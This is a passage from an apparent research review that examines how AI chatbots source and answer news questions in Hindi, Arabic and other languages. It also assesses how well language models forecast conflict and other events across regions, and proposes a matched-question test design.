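| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
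| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Even so, more than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot did not have the right source. Few were mainly about timing, although the researchers suspect that the second row includes some confusion over dates.

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the chatbots often answered Hindi questions from an English page on the same topic. This happened, but the error counts don't show that it was a special weakness in Hindi. Using a different source accounted for 38.5% of the errors in Hindi and 39.5% of those in African French, where accuracy was almost 10 points higher. Hindi had about twice as many errors of this kind as African French, but also about twice as many of other kinds.

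The citations are ambiguous too. English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, more than any Hindi news outlet. The leading Indian news sites were Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%). Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi, and the other two are Indian newsrooms that write in English. A chatbot that relies on those two is using English sources instead of Hindi ones, but not a US or British view of India. Together, the four sites received only about a tenth of the citations, so their ranking is weak evidence about the language of the rest.

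Using English sources doesn't necessarily lead to low accuracy. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet, but average accuracy in Russian was 89.9%. Peec AI found that ChatGPT searched in English more often for Turkish prompts than for prompts in any other language. GPT-5's accuracy in Turkish was only 3 points below its accuracy in English.

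Search tools may have particular trouble finding Hindi pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC far more than the other chatbots did, possibly because some of them respected the BBC's restrictions on crawlers. But Grok 4 averaged only 2.1 BBC citations a day in Hindi, compared with between 7.9 and 9.2 in each of the other five languages. Search engines may have indexed fewer pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or failed to match different spellings of a name.

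The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone in Lucknow might have received more Hindi pages than the test did. The researchers don't choose a single explanation for why English pages came first. There may be more English coverage of these events, the search engines may rank it higher, or the models may write queries that favor it.

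### The merchant sailors

One of the Hindi questions asked what percentage of the world's working merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, and the researchers counted GPT-5's answer of 10% as an error. They use the question as an example of English sources displacing Hindi ones, noting that English-language maritime reports put the share at 10% to 12%.

But the only source GPT-5 cited was sagarsandesh.in, an Indian website. The Indian government's figure is also higher than the BBC's. The Directorate General of Shipping put India's share at about 12% in a presentation for its *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025). News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026) reports an industry estimate of 12.16%, up from 5.2% in 2015, with only modest growth by 2021. The BBC's 7% may therefore have been an old figure, or one that counted sailors differently.

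GPT-5's answer was closer to the Indian government's figure than the answer key was. Another option was 12%, but a chatbot that chose it would have been marked wrong even though that answer agreed with the Indian authorities. The question did not mention the BBC or otherwise indicate whose figure the researchers wanted.

A different kind of failure occurred on an Arabic question about how many residents of the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir the authorities had evacuated because of floods. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found two English reports of 50,000, one from a Ukrainian news agency, but chose 10,000 from the list of options. The 50,000 was probably an earlier count, which would mean the English coverage it found was out of date.

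Asked a question in Turkish, GPT-5 cited the Turkish newspaper Sözcü but got the year of a ceremony wrong. Asked in Russian about an Azerbaijani who had signed a Russian military contract, it cited the Russian-language site Kavkaz.Realii and again chose the wrong answer. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate a shift to English sources, but in both cases GPT-5 cited a source in the language of the question.

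These examples show that the scores measure agreement with one British broadcaster's reporting. That standard is reasonable for the date of a crash but weaker for statistics on which sources differ. A fairer test would accept any figure that a reliable source published and ask the chatbot to name that source. The examples don't overturn the Hindi result, though, since a few disputed questions could not produce a 10-point gap.

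### What journalists found in 14 languages

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists rate whole chatbot answers to questions about the news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

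Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31%, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of missing or misleading sources. The rates for the other three assistants were between 30% and 37%.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says the problem occurs "regardless of language or territory", but the full report warns that the study was not designed to compare languages or countries. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others, but the range is too wide to support the idea that language makes no difference.

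Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link. Georgia's public broadcaster asked for its own reporting but noted that most answers defaulted to "widely available English-language summaries". No broadcaster from Africa, South Asia or the Arab world took part, so the study has no error rate for those regions' languages.

Two of the questions that models answered worst were about Asia. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 46% of answers about why the US had bombed Yemen. The rate was similar, at 48%, for a question about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Changing facts and disputed explanations seem to have mattered more than distance from the US and British press.

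The trade war question also shows how a search can change framing. ChatGPT told Canada's French-language public broadcaster that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. Language alone did not cause the difference, because the chatbots were different and each was asked to use the reporting of the broadcaster it was answering. A chatbot can evidently take its emphasis from the press a user asks it to use.

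The assumptions in a question can also steer the answer. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in English questions about US and Canadian news to make the premise false. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. If someone asks why a government bombed a terrorist camp, a chatbot may likewise accept that the target was a terrorist camp and look for the reason. The researchers did not test questions about contested events, where this would matter most.

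### How much of the news is domestic

Kerche and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on which news outlets' reporting a search returns. They used GDELT to select 1,901 events, some widely reported and some thinly, in nine Latin American countries from 29 April to 29 May 2025. They had GPT-4o mini turn each event into a question, then sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar.

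They varied the user's location and the language of the question separately. A question about Peru could come from Peru or the United States, and in Spanish or English. The study comprised 49,207 requests. For each response, the researchers calculated

domestic share = news outlets from the country of the event / all news outlets returned

and averaged the results for each system and type of user.

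When people searched from the country of the event in its language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The gap was smallest for GPT-4o mini, where it was not statistically significant when compared with Google alone. It was largest for Perplexity, perhaps because Perplexity did not seem to adapt its results to the user's location. When people asked in English or searched from the United States, some models returned more domestic news than search engines and others returned less.

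The search engines account for most of the foreign news that local users receive. More than half of the outlets they returned were foreign before a language model was involved, and the models made the imbalance somewhat worse. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where every system returned more than 50% domestic news. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher domestic share, which suggests that the size of a country's web presence matters.

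However, some foreign sources are not in English, such as a Mexican newspaper's Spanish-language report on Peru. A Peruvian who reads it may miss local detail, but does not necessarily get a US or British account. Kerche and colleagues recommend a mixture of domestic and international sources, but did not measure whether the answers with more domestic news were more accurate.

All four models are now old, and newer ones search more often and read more pages. Latin America also has two widely spoken languages with a large press, unlike much of Africa. No similar audit of news sources appears to exist for Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. An audit would not be hard, because GDELT covers those regions and researchers could send the same questions from Lagos, Lahore and London. For Nigeria and Kenya, asking the questions in English from different locations would show whether a chatbot treats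 a local reader differently from a foreign one.

### Which outlets get the citations

A chatbot could cite many domestic articles and still take nearly all of them from two newspapers. Carragher and Carley (2026) studied this in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*. They compared the news outlets that AI systems cite with the outlets people visit, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

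HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s is each outlet's percentage share of citations or visits. The index is 10,000 if one outlet has them all and 1,000 if ten outlets have equal shares.

In the typical country, citations of news outlets were more concentrated than visits to them for all five of the main systems. Grok's citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits, ChatGPT's 1.35 times and Gemini's 2.08 times. The systems also tended to favor the same outlets, and their rankings matched one another more closely than they matched the ranking by visits. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

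Some of this is unavoidable, because an answer cites only a few sources. The questions behind the data were also mostly in English and weighted toward the United States. A question in English about India would naturally favor India's English-language newspapers over its Hindi ones, however many readers the Hindi papers have. But language does not fully explain the concentration, because even among outlets that publish in English, Carragher and Carley found that citations were more concentrated than visits in 14 of 16 countries.

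The study also examined state-controlled media, using a second collection of questions, about 40% of them in languages other than English. When people asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Searching in the local language can therefore replace the English-language press's framing with a government's.

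Russia and China accounted for most of this difference. State-controlled outlets received 5.3 times as many citations for Russian questions as for English ones, and 2.5 times as many for Chinese questions. The two countries supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 local-language citations. Türkiye supplied 74, including two to state-controlled outlets, and Iran supplied 28, including one. The Turkish and Iranian numbers are too small to show what happens in the Middle East, and the researchers advise against making strong statistical claims from this collection.

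The models may not favor state media. State-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations predicted by their share of visits, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% of their expected share. In Russia, state-controlled outlets received 22% of citations but 29% of visits. A chatbot that cites outlets in proportion to their readership in a country will cite state media often where they have a large audience.

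Suzgun and colleagues provide limited evidence about Arabic. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera, which State Media Monitor counts as state-controlled. Most of the model's other citations to outlets serving the region went to two Egyptian newspapers and the Arabic site of RT, which the Russian state owns. Li and colleagues showed in an experiment on disputed territories that state media articles can change a model's answer, so it matters whether the chatbot tells the reader who runs its sources.

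### Searching in the local language

*CocoonBench* (2026) tested search agents, models that plan and run a series of searches, on questions that required evidence in more than one language. The agents often failed to search in all the necessary languages, even though they might have been able to read the evidence if they had found it. The study concludes that being able to use several languages does not automatically lead a model to search in them.

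Developers could change this through instructions or training. *MARS* (2026) trains agents to decide which language edition of Wikipedia to search. Its instructions describe the language of the question as a useful starting point and call for translating names or writing them in another script where appropriate. A chatbot that followed similar instructions for news could search for a politician by both the Hindi and English spellings of their name.

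The evidence from health questions suggests that local-language searches would bring in more local sources, but it does not show that the answers would be more accurate. To test this, researchers could ask the same chatbot the same questions about events in India while having it search only in English, only in Hindi, or in both. Any difference in accuracy would then come from the search. They would need to check the answers against several outlets, because an answer key from the BBC or from a single Hindi newspaper would favor one of the three conditions.

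Where a language has few pages online, a chatbot may find little even if it searches well. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested chatbots on mental health questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Nepali and Twi, which is widely spoken in Ghana. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Google's AI Overviews gave no sources for 30% of the Hindi answers. Such a steep decline is not inevitable, since Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

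The local-language sources that chatbots find may still come from abroad. Only 2.5% of the citations in Twi answers went to websites with Ghana's national domain. Counting Twi pages on international websites raised the share to 37.6%, and many of those pages were translations. Hausa news could follow the same pattern because foreign broadcasters publish so much of it.

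## Forecasting accuracy by region and language

A model that finds the latest reports on a conflict may still misjudge what happens next. If models score worse on forecasts about Nigeria than on forecasts about Britain, they could know too little about the country, lack current news or misread the news they have. The scoring could also cause the gap, because the usual measures can make equally unskilled forecasts look good in one country and bad in another.

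### Two ways to score a forecast

Most forecasting tests ask for a probability and calculate the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that Kenya's parliament will pass a bill by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bill passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

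F1 suits forecasts that are simply yes or no, such as conflict warnings. It combines precision, the share of warnings that prove right, with recall, the share of events that the forecaster warned about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose violence escalates in 20 of 100 months, and a model issues 30 warnings, 12 of which are right. Its precision is 12/30 = 0.4 and its recall is 12/20 = 0.6, so its F1 score, where higher is better, is 0.48.

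F1 and Brier scores both depend on how often violence escalates, so forecasts with no skill get a worse F1 score but a better Brier score in quieter countries. A forecaster who warns of escalation every month has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of months with an escalation, so F1 = 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.33 if violence escalates in 20% of months and 0.08 if it escalates in 4%. A forecaster who always gives the long-run rate gets a Brier score (lower is better) of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 20% and 0.04 at 4%.

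### How well models forecast in late 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

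Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus support the same conclusion. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. The bots are mostly specialized systems, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

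The comparison with superforecasters has critics. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in ForecastBench date from 2024. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and shows to forecasters along with the market price. As of August 2026, no forecaster, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten that price. A question about a thinly covered place, such as one on a state election in Nigeria, may have no active market whose price a model could use.

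Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus breaks down these results by region or by the language of the question, so we can't tell from them how well the systems forecast events in Nigeria or Bangladesh. ForecastBench separates market questions from questions generated from databases. In its analysis of its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus separates yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions, and gives Tesla's deliveries and a stock market filing by OpenAI as typical subjects. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark made from Metaculus questions, is entirely in English.

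ForecastBench could probably fill part of this gap with data it already has. It draws some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, and many of those should concern particular countries. It currently pools scores on these questions with scores on questions about share prices and economic statistics, so a system could rank above superforecasters overall and still be poor at forecasting violence in Mali.

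### Forecasting escalation in 22 countries

Nemkova appears to have run the only test that compares forecasts by how much English-language coverage a conflict gets. For each of 22 countries, she used the first 44 monthly cases to train a logistic regression and the last 30 to compare it with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. An escalation, meaning 30-day deaths more than 30% above their recent level, occurred in 132 of the 660 test cases.

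She grouped the countries by attention ratio. The least covered had up to 2 English-language articles per conflict event, the middle group 2 to 10, and the most covered more than 10. For comparison, she scored a rule that always answers yes, and another that answers yes if deaths in the past 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before. The table shows F1 scores.

| Method | Least covered | Middle | Most covered |
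|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Recent trend in deaths | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Escalations / test cases | 53 / 210 | 74 / 330 | 5 / 120 |

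Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most covered countries and missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. She also argues that better information at the time of the forecast does not solve the problem, because giving the models event counts lowered both models' scores in the least covered and middle groups.

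### Does press coverage explain the failures?

Llama's F1 was 0.403 in the least covered countries, where escalations made up 25% of cases, and 0.100 in the most covered, where they made up 4%. With those shares, always answering yes produces almost the same fall in F1, so the fall does not show that Llama forecasts better where coverage is thin.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a fairer comparison. The hit rate is the share of escalations a method predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of months without an escalation in which it predicted one. A method that always gives the same answer scores 0, however often violence escalates. The scores below are in percentage points, calculated from Nemkova's published precision and recall.

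| Method | Least covered | Middle | Most covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend in deaths | 13 | 8 | 44 |
| Logistic regression | 11 | 22 | 85 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | −12 | 13 | 0 |
| Llama, with event counts | 8 | −6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | −7 | −10 | 39 |

The logistic regression also does worst on this measure in the least covered countries. It predicted 64% of the escalations there but gave false alarms in 53% of the months without one. Nemkova uses the regression's steady F1 to argue that these conflicts are no harder to forecast than others. The false alarms suggest these conflicts may be harder to forecast, or that ACLED's records of them may be less complete. Either problem would also affect a language model, regardless of its training data.

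The scores for the most covered countries are fragile because they depend on only five escalations. Half of that group's cases come from Belarus and Poland, which had none, so a method could avoid many false alarms just by recognizing that nothing was happening there.

Event counts seem to have helped Llama slightly in the least covered countries, where its score rose from 0 to 8. Its F1 fell, though the earlier F1 was inflated because Llama had answered yes every time. But with 53 escalations the rise could easily be chance, and in the middle group both models did worse with the counts.

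#### What the models had to work with

The test months ran from about September 2023 to February 2026, and the training data for both models ended in late 2023. Without event counts, the models therefore could not tell in nearly all cases whether the past month had been calm or violent. An expert on Somalia who had read no news since 2023 would be in the same position, and might reasonably give the same answer for every month. Always answering yes also maximizes expected F1 when a forecaster cannot distinguish one month from another.

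The logistic regression used figures from the 30 days just before the forecast and was fitted to 968 earlier cases to estimate how often such figures preceded an escalation. The language models' event counts covered the three months before that 30-day period, so they were at least a month old, and did not include deaths.

The definition of escalation may also have caused some of the models' errors. It compares deaths with their recent level, so a violent month raises the level that the next month has to exceed. A model that predicts escalation because the number of events is rising could be wrong more often than right. That could explain the three negative scores with event counts in the second table, although nobody appears to have checked the models' reasoning for this pattern. It cannot explain GPT-4o's score of −12 in the least covered countries, because the model had no event counts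 in that test.

#### Reputation or coverage?

The results for individual countries do not closely track how much media coverage each country receives. If a model catches every escalation and its precision equals the share of months with an escalation, it must have predicted an escalation every month. For other countries, the number of months in which the model predicted an escalation can also be calculated from its precision, its recall and the number of months with an escalation.

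| Country | Articles per conflict event | Escalations in 30 months | Llama's yes answers | GPT-4o's yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 12.12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Israel | 63.9 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

Llama answered yes every month for Israel, which had the most articles per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most articles overall. It never answered yes for Belarus, Poland, Mexico, Colombia or Lebanon. A country's reputation for war explains most of this better than its coverage does, though Colombia and Lebanon are exceptions. Among the least covered countries, GPT-4o answered yes every month for Burkina Faso but in only 11 of 30 months for Yemen and 9 for Somalia.

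Some of this country knowledge was useful. In the middle group, both models scored 13 points above zero without any current information, mainly because they answered yes more often for countries where violence often escalated. Both answered yes every month for Haiti, which had 12 escalations in 30 months, and never for Mexico, which had none. An aid agency could use this kind of knowledge to decide which countries to worry about, but not to predict when violence will escalate there.

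Event counts had very different effects from country to country. In Myanmar, GPT-4o cut its yes answers from 30 to 5 and still predicted all three escalations, which raised its F1 from 0.18 to 0.75. Llama cut its yes answers to 9 and also predicted all three. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is also thinly covered, both models went from predicting most of the seven escalations to predicting none. Neither result is reliable with so few events per country, but Myanmar shows that thin coverage does not always stop a model from using recent figures.

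A country's name may affect a model's forecasts less when the model has more to read. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models dated timelines of five real events and asked what would happen next. They replaced the names and shifted the dates so that the models could not recognize the events. When they restored both, the models' score for probabilities rose by only 1 point out of 100 on average. One event was a conflict between the United States and Iran, but none was a war with little news coverage, where a model may know little besides the country's reputation.

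Nemkova tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated her test on newer models. Her results show that those two models should not be used without search to warn of escalation. The results do not establish whether thin English-language coverage caused the failure.

### What happens when a model reads the news first

Giving a model recent articles is the obvious remedy for missing information. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested this on 150 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training cutoffs, with 25 questions on each of six topics. Four models answered each question first from memory, then with up to ten news excerpts from before the question's date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

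| Model | Geopolitics, no news | Geopolitics, with news | All topics, no news | All topics, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 80% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 84% | 63% | 66% |

News helped every model on finance but none on geopolitics. Only GPT-5, the newest of the four, did better overall with news. With 25 questions per topic, a 4-point drop means one fewer correct answer, so the geopolitics results are stronger evidence that news had no clear benefit than that it did harm.

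The Brier scores in this study should be treated with caution. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40, worse than always answering 50%. If its confidence figures had been probabilities of yes that matched its answers, each correct answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the score could not have exceeded (22 × 0.25 + 3)/25 = 0.34. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1, so the model probably gave its confidence in its own answer. A confident, correct "no" would then have been scored as a confident prediction of yes.

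Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations and identified three ways in which news led them astray:

- Rumor. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model correctly said no from memory. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it said yes.
- Recency. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model switched from a correct no to a wrong yes after reading about record highs.
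- Shifting definitions. A question about applications to MATS, a recurring academic program, brought up articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The model answered about the wrong MATS.

All three problems could be worse for thinly covered events. When there are only a few reports, one rumor makes up more of what the model reads. A foreign correspondent who arrives when fighting breaks out may write nothing when it stops, so the most recent English article on a conflict may describe its worst week. A search for "PDP", the abbreviation for a major party in Nigeria and another in Indian-administered Kashmir, may return results about whichever party has been in the news more. The study did not compare regions, so these are reasonable guesses rather than findings. It also removed questions with little trading and those judged too localized, which may have excluded many regional ones.

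Wang and colleagues found that newer models tended to overestimate the chance that a story dominating the news would continue in the same direction over the next few days. A rule that assumed the past week's pattern would continue did only slightly better than always answering 50%.

News can still help when a system handles it well. The leading entries in the Metaculus tournaments and ForecastBench search for current reports, and Cassi AI's system filters them for relevance and date. Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which should partly offset the influence of recent headlines. Its twelve best in-house bots in spring 2026 all received articles from a news service, so their scores don't show how much the articles contributed.

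Researchers also have to exclude articles written after the question was asked, which may give away the answer. Karkar and Chopra found some despite setting a date limit in their search tool, and removed them. This kind of leak could create a false gap in accuracy between regions, because heavily reported events have more later articles that might slip through than thinly reported ones, which may have none.

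### Forecasting events in the Middle East

Several recent projects focus on the Middle East. *ThinkTank-ME* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLECAT-FOR-ME, a benchmark built from a large database of political events that records who did what to whom, and when. The model receives a series of earlier events and must predict the missing target of the next one, such as whom Iran will threaten.

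The researchers compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They also trained 35 copies of Llama, each on events in a different country or territory, and combined the predictions of the copies that seemed best suited to each question. The table shows the percentage of targets each system named correctly.

| Country or territory | Llama, no extra training | GPT-4o | Combined regional copies |
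|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 11.1% | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Egypt | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| Qatar | 10.1% | 20.8% | 11.5% |
| Iraq | 9.6% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Palestine | 8.3% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| Syria | 17.8% | 18.6% | 23.4% |
| Lebanon | 12.4% | 15.6% | 26.9% |
| Yemen | 34.0% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
| All countries | 15.5% | 23.5% | 24.6% |

GPT-4o did better than the regional copies on Israel and Egypt, which the researchers attribute to heavy news coverage of such countries. Its advantage over the untrained Llama was also larger for Israel (11 points) than for Yemen (4) or Syria (1). This fits the idea that a large model learns more about places that get more press coverage.

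But all three systems did best on Yemen, one of the least covered conflicts in Nemkova's data, probably because a few pairs of opponents account for many of the recorded events there, which makes the target easier to guess. The results don't include a baseline that always names the most frequent target, so we can't tell how much skill the 37.9% or the 51.6% represents. Regional differences in accuracy on this benchmark match coverage for Israel but go against it for Yemen, and neither comparison is fair without that baseline.

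The regional training suggests that structured records can make up for some missing news. The combined copies more than doubled the untrained model's accuracy on Lebanon, from 12.4% to 26.9%, and slightly outperformed GPT-4o overall. A single copy trained on all the countries scored 25.3% on Lebanon, so most of the gain there did not require combining specialized copies.

The paper does not state the languages of the news reports behind the database. If the database drew heavily on English reports, the test would measure how well a model predicts events that the English-language press chose to report. A model with good knowledge of Arabic coverage might correctly predict an event that never entered the database, and the test would count that prediction as wrong.

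*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the war with Iran as it unfolded. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, gave the models only the news that was public at each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The war began after the models' training cutoffs, so they could not have memorized the outcome. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many actors. Their forecasts shifted over time from rapid containment toward a longer war.

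That early optimism might reflect the framing of the first news reports, but a forecaster who knows that many crises end quickly would also be optimistic at first. Interviews with five people in the Middle East helped guide the study's choice of moments and questions, which reduces its dependence on foreign editors. The study did not include a war elsewhere or compare English with local-language articles, so its results describe forecasting in a war and do not establish a regional weakness.

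*ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing specialist models for each question by region, topic and past reliability. Its test case is the Middle East, and it has no results yet.

### Does the language of the question matter?

Although a few studies come close, no published test appears to compare English and local-language forecasts of the same regional events, or to compare forecasts based on English news with forecasts based on local-language news.

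*SocietyBench* could be used to measure a gap in forecasting accuracy between Chinese and English, because its 25,364 questions about probabilities exist in matching versions in both languages. However, Wang and colleagues report only the average of the two. They released the questions and correct answers but not the models' individual responses, so another team would have to run the models again to compare the languages. Even then, results from the benchmark's five events would be weak evidence about forecasting in Hindi, Hausa or Arabic.

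*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to score the power of states and societies throughout countries' histories. Asking in a country's own language instead of English hardly changed the scores. The models often reasoned in English even when the prompt was in another language. If they do the same when they forecast, translating the question may have little effect, and finding no gap between languages would not show that the model had used local knowledge. Judging history differs from forecasting, though, because the events have already been written about at length.

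Predictions about voters may be more sensitive to country and language. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a study of European Parliament elections in which models predicted people's votes from their demographic details. The predictions were poor, and their quality varied across countries and languages. A method can therefore fail unevenly even within Europe, where news coverage is comparatively good.

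Some evidence suggests that models also predict public opinion more accurately for some regions than others. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found smaller errors for countries with a higher GDP per person and more internet users. GDP explained 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet use explained 8% to 24%. Most of the variation had other causes, and the models were estimating survey results, not future events. As with recall of past events, the effects of wealth and the amount of available text are hard to separate.

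### A fair test of regional forecasting

A fair test would need matched questions. Researchers could ask about the same kinds of event in Nigeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, such as whether a minister will leave office, a strike will end or inflation will pass a certain figure. For numerical questions, they could use past data to choose a threshold for each country that would be passed about 30% of the time. Equal rates matter because some models lean heavily toward no. In *SocietyBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 out of 100 on events that did not happen and 46 on events that did. Such a model would appear to forecast better for countries where fewer of the events in the questions happened.

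The rates will never match exactly, so the researchers should compare each Brier score with what a forecaster would get from past frequencies alone:

skill = 1 − B / B₀

B is the model's Brier score and B₀ is the score from always giving the past rate for that kind of event in that country. Suppose a model scores 0.15 in Nigeria on events that happen 30% of the time. B₀ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its skill is 0.29. If it scores 0.05 in Britain on events that happen 5% of the time, B₀ is 0.0475 and its skill is −0.05. The British score looks three times as good, but the model would have done better by repeating the past rate. (These figures are invented.)

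Some countries may still be less predictable than others. Experienced forecasters who live in each country and read its press could answer the same questions to show how accurate forecasts for that country can be. A fixed group of international superforecasters would be a weaker standard, since they may depend on the same English-language reports as the models.

The researchers would then ask the model each question in English and in a local language. Native speakers should write half of the original questions in English and half in the local language, so that translation does not always put the same language at a disadvantage. The researchers would also vary the news the model receives.

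| News given to the model | What the result helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None | Forecasting from parametric knowledge |
| US and British articles | The value of foreign coverage |
| Regional articles in English | The value of the region's English-language press |
| Local-language articles | The value of local-language reporting |
| The same local-language articles, translated into English | Whether the model loses accuracy by reading the original language |
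| All the sources together | Whether the model can combine them |

The test should be run twice, once with ten articles from each group and once with every article a search can find. The first run would compare the quality of the reporting, while the second would also reflect that some groups publish far more than others. If Nigerian newspapers beat foreign ones in the first run but lose in the second, the foreign press's advantage comes from the number of articles it publishes rather than what each one contributes.

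Hiding the country's name in some questions, as *SocietyBench* did, would show whether a model relies on the country's reputation. If its forecast of violence in Mali falls sharply when the name is removed from the same reports, the name was influencing the forecast. The model should answer before the outcome is known, so that it can't recall the outcome or find it in leaked articles. People in each country should decide whether each event happened, using both local-language and English sources, so that an event the foreign press missed isn't counted as a "no".

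Measuring a gap in accuracy between languages would take far fewer questions than measuring one between regions, because the same questions can be asked in both languages. Suppose researchers want to detect an average difference of 0.02 in the Brier score, close to the 0.017 by which superforecasters led the best models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The paper equated that lead with about a year of progress. If the difference in squared error between the English and Hausa versions of a question has a standard deviation of 0.15, about 440 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Comparing Nigeria with Britain requires different questions for each country, and if squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the researchers would need about 1,570 questions per country for the same chance.

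As an easier first step, ForecastBench could publish its results on ACLED questions by country, along with the scores of a forecaster who always predicts the past rate. This would show whether systems that match superforecasters overall also have skill in Myanmar and South Sudan, using far newer systems than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It would not test the effect of language or separate the effects of different newspapers.
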